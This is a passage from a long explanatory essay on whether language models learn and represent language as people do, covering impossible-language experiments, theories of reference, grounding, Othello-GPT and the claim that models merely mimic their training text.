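Later experiments with the same small model disagree even about whether real languages are easier for it than altered ones. Yang, Aoyama and colleagues (2025), in *Anything Goes?*, trained GPT-2 on 12 languages, using translations of the same sentences. In 11 of them, the real language had a lower average perplexity than all its shuffled and reversed versions at every stage they checked. The exception was Italian, which became slightly easier when neighbouring tokens were swapped, but the difference was small enough to be chance.

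Ziv, Lan and Chemla (2025), in *Biasless Language Models Learn Unnaturally*, altered each of nine languages in six different ways and compared how quickly GPT-2 learned the real and altered versions. The real language was easier to learn in 28 of the 54 comparisons, when chance alone would give about 27. The reversed versions of English and Italian were both easier to learn than the originals.

The teams used different texts, ways of dividing words into tokens, and training settings. Ziv and colleagues admit that such choices could reverse the results, but argue that a good measure of learnability shouldn't be so sensitive to them. They are right, and the same objection weakens the earlier results in favour of a humanlike bias. Their count also gives a tiny difference the same weight as a large one, which is a weakness because most of their learning curves almost coincide.

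Neither team found a clean separation between all the real languages and all the impossible ones. In Yang and colleagues' experiment, the real languages tended to be easier, but Russian, Turkish and Arabic had higher perplexity than English shuffled in groups of three tokens. Comparing perplexity across different languages is less useful, because children learn Russian just as well as English, and perplexity depends partly on how a language is split into tokens.

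Jia, Zhang and colleagues (2026) extended the experiment to much larger models in *Scaling Makes It Possible*. The table shows how much each impossible language's perplexity exceeded its control's. A negative figure means the impossible language was easier.

| Change to English | GPT-2 | Llama 3.2, 3 billion parameters | Qwen2.5, 14 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random shuffle | 83.9% | 91.8% | 39.3% |
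| Shuffle fixed by sentence length | 58.3% | 36.6% | 17.0% |
| Even-numbered tokens first, then odd | 30.3% | 15.0% | 10.1% |
| Marker four words after verb | 32.9% | 13.2% | 1.2% |
| Marker four tokens after verb | 8.1% | 0.2% | – |
| Reversal from a random point | 9.9% | 6.9% | 2.9% |
| Full reversal | 1.1% | −0.5% | – |

In the largest model, the gaps nearly disappear for the counting rule and the partial reversal, but the two rule-governed shuffles still have perplexities 10% and 17% above their control. Jia and colleagues conclude that large models rely more on meaning than on grammar, and that their results favour Chomsky's claim. But the larger models had already been trained on English before this training. They may have learned to convert each odd language back into English, as a person might learn to read mirror writing. The results show that large models are very flexible, but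 not which languages they would learn easily as a first language.

### Reading backwards

Critics of the models often cite experiments on reversed text. In *Beyond Human-Like Processing*, Luo, Ramscar and Love (2024) trained GPT-2 models of three sizes on 20 years of neuroscience papers, and trained others on the same papers with the characters reversed. They tested the models on 200 pairs of abstracts, each containing a genuine abstract and a version whose findings neuroscientists had altered. They counted the abstract with the lower perplexity as the model's choice.

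The backward models were slightly more accurate than the forward ones at picking out the real findings, though the difference could easily be chance, and the largest models of both types beat human experts. Bolhuis and colleagues cite this as evidence that models do not distinguish normal English from reversed English. But the backward models had higher perplexity at every size, meaning that they predicted the text less well. The difficulty of items for the backward models also correlated even more weakly with their difficulty for experts, at 0.05 on average, against 0.13 for the forward models.

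Reversal is also a weak test of whether a learner prefers the structures of human language. For any two words a and b in sequence, the rules of probability give:

P(a) × P(b | a) = P(b) × P(a | b)

The same holds for longer texts, so a perfect predictor would do equally well in both directions. Reversing the words also keeps phrases together. "The keys to the cabinet" becomes "cabinet the to keys the", in which "cabinet the" is still a phrase inside a larger one. A learner that strongly preferred nested phrases might find reversed English no harder than English. Ziv and colleagues accept that full reversal does not directly conflict with hierarchical structure, though they say it breaks universal rules, such as those governing what pronouns can refer to. Partial reversals and swaps that cut across phrases are better tests.

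### How people handle impossible rules

In *Broca's Area and the Language Instinct* (2003), Musso, Moro and colleagues taught German speakers some real rules of Italian or Japanese, as well as "unreal" rules that used the same words but broke principles that Chomsky's tradition considers universal. Some of the unreal rules depended on counting words. As the volunteers learned, activity in Broca's area, a region on the left side of the brain important for language, increased only for the real rules. For the unreal rules, activity increased in the matching area on the right.

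Both sides cite this study. Bolhuis and colleagues take it to show that the human brain distinguishes possible from impossible languages. Futrell and Mahowald point out that the volunteers learned the impossible version of Italian about as accurately and quickly as the real one. If so, people fail the test that critics set for models. The Max Planck Institute for Human Cognitive and Brain Sciences describes the study differently on its page *Artificial grammar learning*, which states that people can learn a new language if it follows natural principles but not if it breaks them.

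The accounts conflict about what people could learn, but the brain result does not depend on the volunteers having failed. Hunter notes that adults might learn a simple counting rule as they would solve a puzzle, using abilities other than the language faculty. *No Such Thing as a General Learner* (Chemla and Nefdt, 2024) describes a weaker version of Chomsky's claim that would also fit, in which people are strongly biased against such languages rather than unable to learn them.

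GPT-2 seems to handle the two types of rule alike. Kallini and colleagues recorded a model's internal activity as it read a sentence with a plural subject. They inserted that activity while the model read the same sentence with a singular subject, then checked whether it predicted the plural marker. In the control and both counting languages, information about whether the subject was singular or plural stayed at the subject's position until about the third layer, then moved to the position just before the marker.

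This seems to differ from the volunteers, whose brains responded differently to real and unreal rules, but the comparison is loose because each GPT-2 model learned only one language, from scratch, while the volunteers already spoke German. For a closer comparison, researchers could teach both types of rule to a single model that already knew a language, and check whether it used the same internal mechanism for both.

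### The poverty of the stimulus

Another argument for a human inductive bias starts from what children learn successfully. It runs roughly as follows:

1. Children reliably learn certain rules, such as forming a question by moving the main clause's "is".
2. The sentences they hear would also fit other rules, such as moving the first "is".
3. A learner with no preference among these rules would not reliably choose the right one.
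4. So children must have some preference that the sentences did not give them.

The conclusion is hard to deny, but it doesn't settle whether the bias is absolute or specific to language. Small transformers trained by Ahuja and colleagues often favoured the hierarchical rule for forming questions, although nobody had built that rule into them.

One explanation is that ordinary sentences provide indirect evidence. A learner can compare two grammars by how probable they make everything it has heard:

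odds after = odds before × P(sentences | grammar A) / P(sentences | grammar B)

Suppose that grammar A makes each sentence 1% more probable than grammar B does, although no single sentence rules out either. After 100 sentences, the odds have shifted towards A by a factor of 1.01¹⁰⁰, or about 2.7. After 1,000 sentences, the factor is about 21,000. A weak initial preference can then be enough for the learner to settle on A, provided the learner hears enough sentences and can use the small differences.

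Bolhuis and colleagues say that children can build some structures without any relevant input, and that they pass through stages in which they use structures that the adults around them do not. An error that follows a rule from another human language, for example, is unlikely to come from the statistics of what the child has heard. Such errors are better evidence for a specifically human bias than the fact that children eventually form questions correctly. Futrell and Mahowald accept that models and children follow different paths as they learn, but they think that any successful learner helps to show which biases are sufficient for learning language.

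### What a child hears and what a model reads

Yang and colleagues treat 10 million words as the amount of language a child receives in the first two to five years. The Qwen2.5 models trained on about 18 trillion tokens. If we treat a token as a word, a child would need 3.6 million to 9 million years to hear that much at that rate. So the success of large models can't show that a model of this kind could learn language from a child's experience.

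Small models are more informative. Yang and colleagues trained theirs on only about 10 million words of English, or the equivalent in another language, and the models still learned real word order more easily than nearly all the impossible alternatives. Kallini and colleagues used the larger BabyLM collection. After about 1,500 training steps, changing how their near-English model internally represented the subject's number changed its choice of marker in nearly 100% of cases. A general-purpose network can therefore learn to use an abstract feature such as number from roughly as many words as a person encounters in childhood.

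This is still a long way from what a young child can do. Holding a conversation takes more than preferring English to scrambled English, and the intervention used simple sentences that all followed the same pattern. BabyLM also includes material most toddlers don't read: books, film subtitles and articles from Simple English Wikipedia. Bowers and Mitchell add that a recent attempt to give networks useful biases before training did not greatly reduce the amount of data they needed.

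Children also get much more than words, because they can see what people are talking about and get replies when they speak. A model trained on the same number of words has less information, so its failures wouldn't prove that children need an inborn grammar. Its successes would be stronger evidence that they don't need one, provided the text was like what children hear.

Bolhuis and colleagues also contrast the 20 watts the brain uses with the 70 megawatts needed to run a data centre with 100,000 processors. But that comparison is about industrial systems, and Futrell and Mahowald estimate that training the sort of small model linguists use costs about 36 cents in electricity.

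### Whether hard problems force similar solutions

Models might come to process language as people do even if they learn it differently. The harder a problem is, the fewer ways there are to solve it, and the more likely two successful systems are to share a mechanism. Far fewer designs can fly, for example, than can hold down a pile of paper. Futrell and Mahowald think language may be hard enough for models and people to converge in this way. They cite similarities between artificial networks and the brain's visual system, and evidence that networks with different designs can arrive at similar representations.

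Resnik's aliens, who become superb conversationalists by reading nearly everything ever written, are meant to undermine the expectation that language models work like us. He also gives a real example, in which sharks find prey by detecting electric fields while dolphins use echoes. He argues that language is less likely than vision to force a single solution, because it consists of very different subproblems. Futrell and Mahowald reply that people seem to process sound, grammar and meaning together much more than this suggests. They add that dolphin scientists would learn a lot from sharks whose brains they could examine. That is probably true and is a reason to study the models, but it is no reason to expect them to work like us.

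Resnik's example from computing shows how systems can give the same answers by different steps. In the Fibonacci sequence 1, 1, 2, 3, 5, 8, each number after the first two is the sum of the previous two. A program can find the tenth number by keeping track of the last two, which takes 8 additions. Another can work backwards, splitting the tenth number into the ninth and eighth, then splitting each of those in turn. If it doesn't store its intermediate results, it needs 54 additions. Both programs answer 55, but the second slows down much more for later numbers in the sequence.

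Psychologists similarly study the steps in reading by measuring how long people spend on each word. A model's probabilities help to predict these times, because people tend to slow down at unexpected words. But Resnik cites a 2023 finding by Oh and Schuler that larger models predict reading times less well than smaller ones. So making a model better at predicting text can make it less like a human reader. Memory may be one reason. Kallini and Potts (2025), in *Language models as tools for investigating the distinction between possible and impossible natural languages*, note that many models, unlike people, have in effect perfect memory over long stretches of text.

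Models and people are therefore more likely to converge on some features of language processing than on others. Any system that makes English verbs agree with their subjects in new sentences has to keep track somehow of whether the subject is singular or plural, and BERT and GPT-2 both do. The task doesn't require a system to forget the start of a long sentence or to slow down where people do.

### Comparing models with brains

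Luo and colleagues acknowledge that models trained to predict words can also predict people's brain activity during language processing quite accurately. In a typical study of this kind, researchers scan people while they read or listen, and give the same sentences to a model. They then predict the activity at each point in the brain as a weighted sum of the numbers in the model's vector:

predicted activity = w₁v₁ + w₂v₂ + … + wₖvₖ

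Researchers choose the weights using some of the sentences and test the predictions on others. Accurate predictions show that the model's vectors contain information related to brain activity, but not that the brain computes that information in the same way, or even that both represent the same thing. Sentence length, for instance, might affect both the vectors and the brain activity. Resnik similarly says that researchers who find correlations between two black boxes still have to explain the steps in each.

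A stricter comparison would use sentences that contain the same words in different roles, such as "The dog chased the cat" and "The cat chased the dog." Vectors that captured only a sentence's topic could not predict how brain activity differs between the two. If a model's vectors did predict the difference, including for new animals and actions, that would be evidence that the model and the brain share a representation of who did what to whom.

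### Experiments that could settle the point

Researchers do not yet agree on which languages are impossible. Leivada, Montero and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Model probabilities cannot reliably distinguish between possible and impossible language*, call the ordering of languages in the original experiment arbitrary, because no theory establishes how much worse one violation is than another. Kallini and Potts suggest starting with clear cases, including rules that linguists have already proposed as impossible. Models are useful partly because researchers can train them on any language. Testing whether children could learn an impossible language would mean depriving them of normal language, which would be deeply unethical, and the languages adults already know would affect their learning.

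Kallini and Potts propose using the results to change the models. For example, researchers could limit a model's memory and check whether it then separated possible from impossible languages more sharply. If it did, they could use the model to make new predictions about people. Hunter's comparison between phrases and counting would be a good place to start, using the same distances in both languages and several training settings so that a change of tokeniser could not reverse the result.

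The best evidence that models learn and process language as people do would come from a model trained on a realistic record of what one child hears. It would have to learn rules based on phrases more easily than rules based on counting words over the same distance, make children's mistakes in roughly the order that children make them, and have difficulty at the same words where human readers slow down. If models kept needing far more language than children, or learned counting rules just as easily, that would be good evidence for the view in Chomsky's tradition that they lack the biases people bring to language. Lupyan could accept that result and still say that the models have learned to use language, though not in the way children do.

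## Whether text alone can connect words to the world

Critics like Bender and Koller argue that a model trained only on text could master the grammar of English and still have no connection to anything English is about. When a model writes "Barack Obama was born in Hawaii", people tend to confuse the question of whether the word "Obama" refers to Obama with the question of whether anything inside the network represents him.

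A word can refer to something even if the system that produced it doesn't represent that thing. For example, the name "Shakespeare" on a photocopy refers to the poet, although nothing inside the photocopier represents him. A system can also represent something without using a word for it, as neurons in the visual part of the brain do with edges.

### How a name comes to refer

One natural view is that a name refers to whoever fits the speaker's beliefs about its bearer. On this view, you can use "Barack Obama" to talk about Obama because you know that he, and only he, was the 44th president of the United States. If this view is right, a system without beliefs cannot refer to anyone.

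Saul Kripke argued that a speaker can use a name to refer to someone even if what she believes about that person is false. On his view, Lucy can talk about Peano even though she has only read something false about him. Steffen Koch's *Babbling Stochastic Parrots?* gives a similar example. Martha first hears of Obama from a conspiracy theorist, who tells her falsely that he was not born in the United States. When she then asks whether Barack Obama is still alive, she is asking about Obama.

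In Kripke's explanation, someone first gives a person or thing a name, as Obama's parents did. Other people then pick up the name from those who already use it and pass it on. Martha can refer to Obama because a chain of such exchanges leads back from her to him, even if she knows nothing about the chain.

Hilary Putnam made a similar argument about words for kinds of thing. Many English speakers cannot tell an elm from a beech. But if one of them points at an elm and says "This is a beech", he says something false, so his word "beech" must still refer to beeches. Putnam thought ordinary speakers defer to people who know about trees. He also imagined a planet called Twin Earth, where the liquid in the rivers looks and behaves like water but has a different chemical composition. Before anyone knew chemistry, people on the two planets would have believed the same things about what they called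 "water", but they would have been talking about different liquids. The example is awkward for the view that a word's conceptual role settles what it refers to, because the role would be the same on both planets.

### Extending the theory to models

Mandelkern and Linzen (2023), in *Do Language Models' Words Refer?*, use these theories to answer the common objection that a model receives only strings of symbols, which do not by themselves determine what they are about. They reply that people wrote the training text, and when those people wrote "Obama" they were already at the end of a chain that led back to him. A model cannot inspect that chain, but Martha can't either, so a lack of experience or accurate knowledge cannot be what stops a model's words from referring.

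On their account, the key question is whether a model belongs to a community of speakers, as Martha does. They leave this open but note that chatbots converse much as other members do. Membership might require drawing some of the usual inferences, such as from "This is an elm" to "This is a tree". That would not be a great obstacle, because such inferences connect words with other words and are common in text.

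They end with a thought experiment about Izzy, who has spent his whole life in a sensory deprivation chamber. His only contact with the outside is a screen that displays text and sends messages in response to his brainwaves. Over time he learns to send messages such as "Get me out of here!" Most people would probably say that he has joined our community and that his words refer to things he has never seen. The example is good evidence that isolation does not prevent reference. It is weaker evidence about models, because Izzy is a person who wants to get out, and that may be why we readily count him as a speaker.

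### Whether passing on a name takes an intention

Kripke added the condition that people who learn a name must intend to use it for the same thing as the person they heard it from. Someone who names a pet aardvark "Napoleon" does not intend this. If models have no intentions, the chain would seem to break when they are trained.

Mandelkern and Linzen think a very slight intention would be enough. They point out that small children use names successfully without any clear idea of what a speech community is. They leave open whether a model could have even such a slight intention, and cite the philosopher Gary Ostertag, who develops the case that it could not.

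In *What does it take to establish reference in LLMs?*, Koch assumes for the sake of argument that models have no mental states. He separates learning a name from using it later. A speaker needs the right intention when she learns the name, but afterwards she only has to avoid forming a conflicting one. A model without mental states meets this second condition because it forms no intentions. For the learning stage, he argues that a model's design serves the same function as intention does in people. People are free to start calling an aardvark Napoleon, so only their intentions keep them to the old use. A model lacks that freedom because its developers build it to use words as its training text does.

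In *Large Language Models and the Varieties of Meaning (Reply to Koch)* (2025), Mitchell Green calls this strategy needlessly controversial. He objects that models learn words as vectors, which is apparently not how people learn them, and that a model cannot see that a beach ball is red. Koch answers that he is comparing what models and people do with names, not how they do it, and that the point of Kripke's theory is that speakers need not be able to recognise what they name. Both answers seem right. Names that many people share are a harder problem for Koch. Imitating how people use "John Smith" in general does not pick out one John Smith. Unless the surrounding words do, there may be no fact about which one the model's text is about.

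Green suggests a simpler way for a model's words to refer to things in the world. Someone who utters the Swahili sentence "Mbwa anabweka", treating the first word as a noun and the second as a verb, has used a word that refers to dogs, even if she has no idea what it means. Models are also sensitive to grammar, so their words would refer too. Koch replies that speaking a language also requires an intention to speak it. He borrows the example of an English speaker whose cough happens to sound like "go" but who hasn't said the word. Green can agree that the cough was not a word, because grammar played no part in producing it.

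Jessica Pepp argues in *Reference without intentions in large language models* (2025) that reference does not require intention. In Millière and Buckner's summary, her argument is that people sometimes refer to things involuntarily, and that mechanical repetition can be enough to pass on a name. Someone who mutters "Obama" in her sleep, for example, has plausibly produced a name for Obama without intending anything. In her talk *Is LLM Meaning an Illusion?*, Pepp distinguishes the meaning that words get from a speaker's beliefs and intentions from the meaning they get from the language itself. She argues that human speech has both kinds, while a model's text has only the second.

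Pepp's position is the most natural way to extend Kripke's theory to models, but each dropped requirement makes reference easier to achieve and less informative. By her standard, the symbols Searle's man hands out of the Chinese room refer to hamburgers, though he has no idea that they do. A critic who says that models produce form without meaning could accept this and deny only that the model grasps anything. There is therefore a fairly strong case that a model's familiar names refer, but it does very little to show that the model understands them.

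### Libraries, and names for new things

Some researchers, including the psychologist Alison Gopnik, regard language models as cultural technologies like the library and the printing press, which pass on what people have said without adding anything. In *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?*, Lederman and Mahowald (2024) ask how such a technology could write meaningful sentences that nobody has written before. They work toward an answer by considering simpler machines first.

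A photocopier that copies a page by accident still produces meaningful sentences. If a program picks single words at random from a collection of texts, each word keeps its meaning, but Lederman and Mahowald would not count the result as a sentence, even if it happened to be "Shakespeare was born in 1564", because nothing connected the words to one another. A program that replaces the name in an existing sentence with another name might produce "Barack Obama was born in 1564". That sentence is false but meaningful, even if nobody has ever written it, because the words come from people and the program reliably preserves the structure that connects them.

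One proposal is that language models preserve the intelligibility of their training text. Preserving grammar alone would not be enough, because a sentence can be grammatical and still be nonsense, such as "You apply the toy and serve fighter hair into the blackmail." Models trained on intelligible text mostly write intelligible text, and would presumably write gibberish if trained on it. So a new sentence can inherit its meaning from the training text without the model having any beliefs or intentions.

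This account requires the words to be in the training text already. Lederman and Mahowald therefore asked GPT-4 to choose a historical person, invent an unrelated name for that person, and state true facts about them. It wrote about "Marion Starlight", who sat on the Committee of Public Safety during the French Revolution and was executed during the Thermidorian Reaction. The name seems to refer to Robespierre, though it is very unlikely that anyone had used it for him before. In a harder version of the task, the model names the parts of a picture it has just drawn with keyboard characters. Lederman and Mahowald expected models to be able to do this but did not measure how reliably they did.

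A defender of the library view could say that the new name gets its reference from some person's intentions. Lederman and Mahowald consider four groups of people:

- **Raters**, who judge a model's answers during post-training. But models without this training probably coin names well enough too.
- **Developers**, who might intend all of the model's output to be meaningful, as the makers of a thermometer intend every reading to be a temperature. But two teams could build the same model, one to converse and the other only to measure how probable sentences are. It would be odd if only the first model's names referred to anything.
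- **Users**, who ask for the name. But a random text generator could produce the same request by chance.
- **Readers**, who work out whom the name is for. Lederman and Mahowald find this the most promising answer. Its weakness is that readers can also make sense of marks that the wind has left in the sand.

The example of the two teams is also a problem for *Does ChatGPT refer with Names?*, a reply to Koch. The paper denies that a model's names belong to human chains of communication and attributes their reference to the intentions behind the model's design.

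Lederman and Mahowald think it is simpler, at least for anyone who accepts interpretationism, to say that the model itself intends the name to refer to Robespierre. Millière and Buckner report Pepp's more modest suggestion that a model might have a basic ability to have a particular thing in mind, without full beliefs or intentions.

The Robespierre case may need even less. Kripke allowed that people can introduce a name by description, as when someone decides to call whoever committed a murder "Jack". GPT-4's description consists of ordinary words that already refer, so if it fits only Robespierre, it might make "Marion Starlight" refer to him. If the description contained a mistake and fitted nobody, but the name still referred to Robespierre, something else would have to connect the name with him. An obvious candidate is a state of the network that is also active when the model writes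 "Robespierre". Whether such a state exists and would be about Robespierre are questions about representation.

### What makes an internal state a representation

Engineers often call any pattern of activity in a network a representation. Philosophers usually require more, and Millière and Buckner identify two conditions on which philosophical theories have converged. The pattern has to carry information about the thing it represents, meaning that it varies reliably with that thing, and the system has to use that information to guide what it does. Smoke carries information about fire, but it represents nothing to a tree, which makes no use of the information. Researchers test these conditions when they train a probe on a network's activity and then change that activity to see what happens.

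A representation must also be capable of being wrong. Suppose a state in a frog's brain makes it flick out its tongue. Flies usually cause this state, but bees sometimes do, and a frog that snaps at a bee seems clearly to have made a mistake. But if the state represented whatever caused it, it would represent "fly or bee" and could never be wrong.

Most theories explain how a mental state can misrepresent by appealing to its function. A state in a frog's brain that evolved because it helped frogs catch flies has the function of indicating flies, so it misrepresents when a bee sets it off. Learning can also give a state a function. On these theories, a language model represents the world only if its training gave some of its states the function of carrying information about it.

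There is good evidence that models trained only on text contain information about the world. *The Vector Grounding Problem* describes several early results. Researchers could estimate the coordinates of cities from the internal activity of these models, and could tell better than chance whether two countries shared a border. After a few examples, GPT-3 could match new colour words with numerical codes for the colours. It could also learn to use directions such as "left" and "right" in a small grid made of text characters, even when the researchers rotated the grid. In another study, researchers compared 12 models trained only on text with 14 trained only on images, and found that simple mathematical mappings could translate between the vectors of the two groups.

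A match in structure is not enough for representation, because the same structure can match many different things. The series 1, 2, 3 has the same order as Monday, Tuesday, Wednesday and as small, medium, large. Nothing in the numbers determines which of these they stand for, or whether they stand for anything. A richer structure narrows the possibilities, but something still has to connect it to a particular part of the world.

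### Whether training gives a network the function of tracking the world

*The Vector Grounding Problem*, by the philosophers Dimitri Coelho Mollo and Raphaël Millière (final version February 2026), argues that models trained only on text can have the right kind of connection to the world. Text carries information about the world because people who live in the world wrote it. The connection is indirect, but most people also learned about enriched uranium indirectly, and their thoughts are still about uranium. The remaining question is whether training selects internal states because they carry this information.

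The philosopher Patrick Butlin doubted in 2021 that next-token prediction could do this. An example with invented figures shows why. Suppose that 70% of the texts that ask whether the Great Wall of China is visible from the Moon answer "yes", and 30% correctly answer "no". In training, the penalty for each token is −ln p, where p is the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next. If the model gives "yes" a probability of p and "no" a probability of 1 − p, its average penalty is:

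−(0.7 × ln p + 0.3 × ln(1 − p))

A model that copies the proportions in the text gives the false statement a probability of 0.7 and has an average penalty of about 0.61. A model that favours the truth gives it a probability of 0.1 and has a penalty of about 1.64. Training would therefore push the second model towards the first, because it rewards matching what people write, whether or not it is true.

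Coelho Mollo and Millière answer that most models receive further training. In post-training, raters typically reward answers for being accurate as well as helpful. Training now preserves an internal state that helps the model say "no" about the Great Wall because that answer is true, so the state acquires the function of tracking the facts. If the model later gives a false answer because that state has the wrong value, it has misrepresented the world, just as the frog did.

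Selection can make a state indicate something in the world even when the judge is imperfect. The frog's ancestors sometimes ate things that did them no good, but the state could still evolve to indicate flies because it helped them often enough. This weakens the objection that raters reward what they believe, so a model learns to track their beliefs. The objection is still a real difficulty for questions on which raters are often wrong, but it has less force where the reward depends on a check that nobody's opinion can change, such as whether a program runs.

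*Meaning and understanding in large language models* raises a different worry, that models might be just as successful without any such connection to the world. A model could answer accurately by tracking what reliable people write, without having any states that track the facts themselves. A model that did track the facts would be expected to give the same answers to familiar questions, so accuracy alone cannot show which kind of model it is.

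Some people think the account attributes representations to too many systems. In a comment on a blog post about *The Vector Grounding Problem*, Wojciech Kryszak points out that engineers also tune a simple industrial controller until its internal states guide it successfully. Coelho Mollo and Millière could accept that such a controller represents, say, temperature. They do not claim that a system with representations has a mind or understands anything, and they note that neurons that represent edges do not understand edges.

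### Othello-GPT

The best evidence that next-token prediction can produce a representation of something other than text comes from a small model trained on the board game Othello. Two players place discs on an eight-by-eight board. Each new disc must trap one or more of the opponent's discs in a straight line between itself and another of the player's discs, and the trapped discs then change colour. Whether a move is legal therefore depends on the colours of discs all over the board.

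In 2023 Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a transformer only on lists of Othello moves, such as "d3, c5", without giving it the rules or any description of the board. They then trained probes that could read from its internal activity which squares were empty and which player's discs were on the others. As Millière and Buckner report, a later study by Neel Nanda and colleagues found that even very simple probes could do this.

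The researchers then changed the network's activity so that it registered a different colour on one square, and checked which moves it predicted next. The opening of a game illustrates what this tests. A game starts with white discs on d4 and e5 and black discs on d5 and e4. Black plays d3, which traps the white disc on d4 and turns it black. White can now legally play c3, c5 or e3.

Suppose that someone changes the network's activity so that d4 still counts as white. On that board, White could no longer play c3, but could play d2, d6 or f4 as well as c5 and e3. A network that used its internal board would change its predictions to match, while one that relied on which moves had followed "d3" in training would not, because d2, d6 and f4 are never legal at that point in a real game. In the experiments, the network's predictions changed to fit the altered board.

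So the network carries information about the board and uses it. Coelho Mollo and Millière suggest that it also has the function of tracking the board, because tracking the discs is the most efficient way to predict legal moves. If so, training on prediction alone can sometimes give a network this function, which Butlin doubted. On a causal account, the network represents an Othello board and not just an abstract grid, because the lists it learned from came from Othello. This holds even though any game with the same structure would have produced the same lists.

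### How good a world model has to be

People often describe Othello-GPT as having a world model. Millière and Buckner define the term as a representation that preserves the structure of some part of a system's environment and affects what the system does. Othello-GPT meets that definition but not more demanding ones.

Later research found that the network seems to combine many local rules, some of which conflict, rather than use a single set of rules for the whole board, as a coherent world model would. One such rule might be "if Black has just played a1 and there is a black disc on a3, count a2 as black". This gives the right result if there is a disc on a2 and the wrong one if a2 is empty. With enough such rules, the network can be right nearly all the time without having learned how Othello works in general.

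The network still has states that stand for squares and affect its moves, as the earlier finding showed. But this finding shows that the network works out the board less tidily than a probe's success in reading the whole board suggests. It also gives a reason to expect errors in unusual positions.

There is no evidence that Othello-GPT tries out sequences of moves on its internal board before choosing one, though one might also expect a world model to support planning. A driver who has memorised the turns on her way home is in a similar position. She relies on some knowledge of the city, but she will have trouble if a road is closed.

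Othello is also very different from the world that people write about. A list of moves determines every disc on the board, whereas text leaves most things out, and the people who write it get things wrong, disagree and make things up. In 2026 Millière and Buckner still describe it as more controversial whether full-scale language models use structural matches with the real world. The results on cities and colours suggest that they might, but finding a city's coordinates in a model's activity does not show that the model uses them when it gives directions. To show that, researchers would need interventions like the ones on the Othello board.

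### Pictures and robots

Coelho Mollo and Millière argue that learning from images as well as text, as many current models do, is neither necessary nor sufficient to connect words with things. They imagine a device that records everything millions of people see, hear and do throughout their lives, and a network that learns to predict the next few seconds of these recordings. The network would have far more information than a language model, but it would still be learning from records of other people's contact with the world, and its only task would be to continue them.

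CLIP, an early model trained on images and captions, learned to tell which caption belonged with which image. If someone had captioned a photograph of a wolf "my dog", training would have rewarded CLIP for matching the two. CLIP was scored against the pairings in its data, much as a language model in pretraining is scored against the next token. On this account, a text-only model that raters had rewarded for accuracy could be better connected to the world than CLIP was.

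A robot body doesn't by itself connect a language model's words to the world. In a 2022 system called SayCan, a language model turned requests such as "bring me an apple" into simple steps for a robot to carry out. The model wasn't trained on the robot's successes and failures, so its internal states were the same as they would have been without a robot. By contrast, a 2020 experiment trained an agent in a simulated room. When the agent looked at an unfamiliar object, it received a sentence such as "This is a dax". It was later told to pick up a dax, and got a reward only if it did. Training kept the agent's internal state for "dax" because that state helped it find the right object.

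In their blog post on *The Vector Grounding Problem*, Coelho Mollo and Millière say that newer robot models are more like the second case. Google's Gemini Robotics and Physical Intelligence's π series learn from images, language, the robot's own bodily states and records of its movements together. At least some of the models' states persist because they help the robot produce some outcome.

Training a robot to handle objects gives the clearest answer to the worry about raters, because a robot that reaches for an apple and misses has failed whatever anyone believes. How much this helps depends on what the developers reward. If they train the robot only to imitate recorded movements, it is again judged against a record of what people did. Handling apples also gives a robot no contact with Robespierre or inflation. Robots would have to rely on text for most of what people talk about, as people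 largely do.

### Tests that could settle the point

Researchers could test Butlin's doubt directly by controlling the text a model is trained on. They could simulate a town and generate text by characters who live in it. Most characters would say that the bakery is north of the river, though it is south. They would also record the routes they walked, which would fit only the true location. The researchers would then train a model on this text and look for an internal state that encodes the bakery's position.

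If the state encoded the true position, and changing it changed the routes that the model wrote, then prediction alone would have produced a state that tracks the town better than its inhabitants' statements do. If the model only repeated the false statement in one context and the correct routes in another, with no internal connection between them, Butlin's doubt would look justified. The researchers could then test Coelho Mollo and Millière's claim about post-training by rewarding the model for directions that led to the bakery and seeing whether such a state appeared.

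A similar experiment could test which internal states a coined name depends on. After a model had introduced "Marion Starlight", researchers could replace the activity linked to that name with the model's activity when it writes about Danton, another revolutionary. If the model then stated facts about Danton under the name "Marion Starlight", the new name would depend on the same internal states as the old ones.

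Experiments of this kind cannot settle whether a state's function is what makes it a representation. A network that came together by chance, with exactly the same weights as a trained one, would give the same answers and respond to interventions in the same way. But it would have no history of selection, so on Coelho Mollo and Millière's theory none of its states would represent anything. Anyone who finds that hard to accept will want an account of representation that depends only on what a system can do now, and will then need another way to explain why the frog is wrong about the bee.

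## Whether mimicry explains what the models do

A language model could have internal states that track the world and still succeed mostly because it has read so much similar text. People who call the models mimics usually mean something like this, but they have different explanations in mind. A model might look up its answers, join memorised passages, fill the gaps between familiar cases, or apply an enormous number of narrow rules. Evidence against one of these explanations may not count against the others, so we need to ask what each one predicts.

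### Looking up the answer

In 1981 Ned Block imagined a machine that converses sensibly by searching a database of all possible exchanges. When someone types a remark, the machine finds a stored conversation that starts with everything typed so far and sends back the next line. Block meant this as a counterexample to the Turing test. The machine would pass, but it only matches strings, so passing can't be enough for intelligence.

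Nobody could build a machine that stores every sensible conversation, because there are too many. If a speaker had only ten sensible choices for each word, there would be 10¹⁰⁰ conversations of 100 words, and the observable universe has only about 10⁸⁰ atoms. Language models are too small to store even their training text. At 16 bits per parameter, Llama 3.1 405B has room for about 6.5 trillion bits, which is less than half a bit for each of its more than 15 trillion training tokens. It takes one bit to record which of two equally likely words came next.

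Millière and Buckner cite evidence that models memorise some passages word for word, but that their capacity to do so is limited and they also write text found nowhere in their training data. A lookup table would have no reply to a message that wasn't in it, so no current model is Block's machine. His example still shows why we can't tell from a good conversation how a system produced it.

### Joining passages and filling gaps

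"On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots" (2021) describes a language model as a system that stitches together sequences from its training data. If this is right, we should be able to divide a model's text into pieces that people had already written. We always can if the pieces are short enough, because people have used nearly every word before. The new text that models write is evidence against the idea that they stitch together whole paragraphs. If the pieces are only two or three words long, the hard part is choosing ones that make sense together, and stitching does not explain how a model does that.

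Interpolation is a better explanation. A learner interpolates when it handles a new case by its similarity to cases it knows. Suppose someone has memorised the squares of the whole numbers from 1 to 10 and joins them with straight lines. For 4.5, the line between 16 and 25 gives 20.5, close to the true square of 20.25. But extending the last line, which runs from 81 to 100, gives 290 for the square of 20, and the right answer is 400. A learner that interpolates should therefore succeed near familiar cases and fail far from them.

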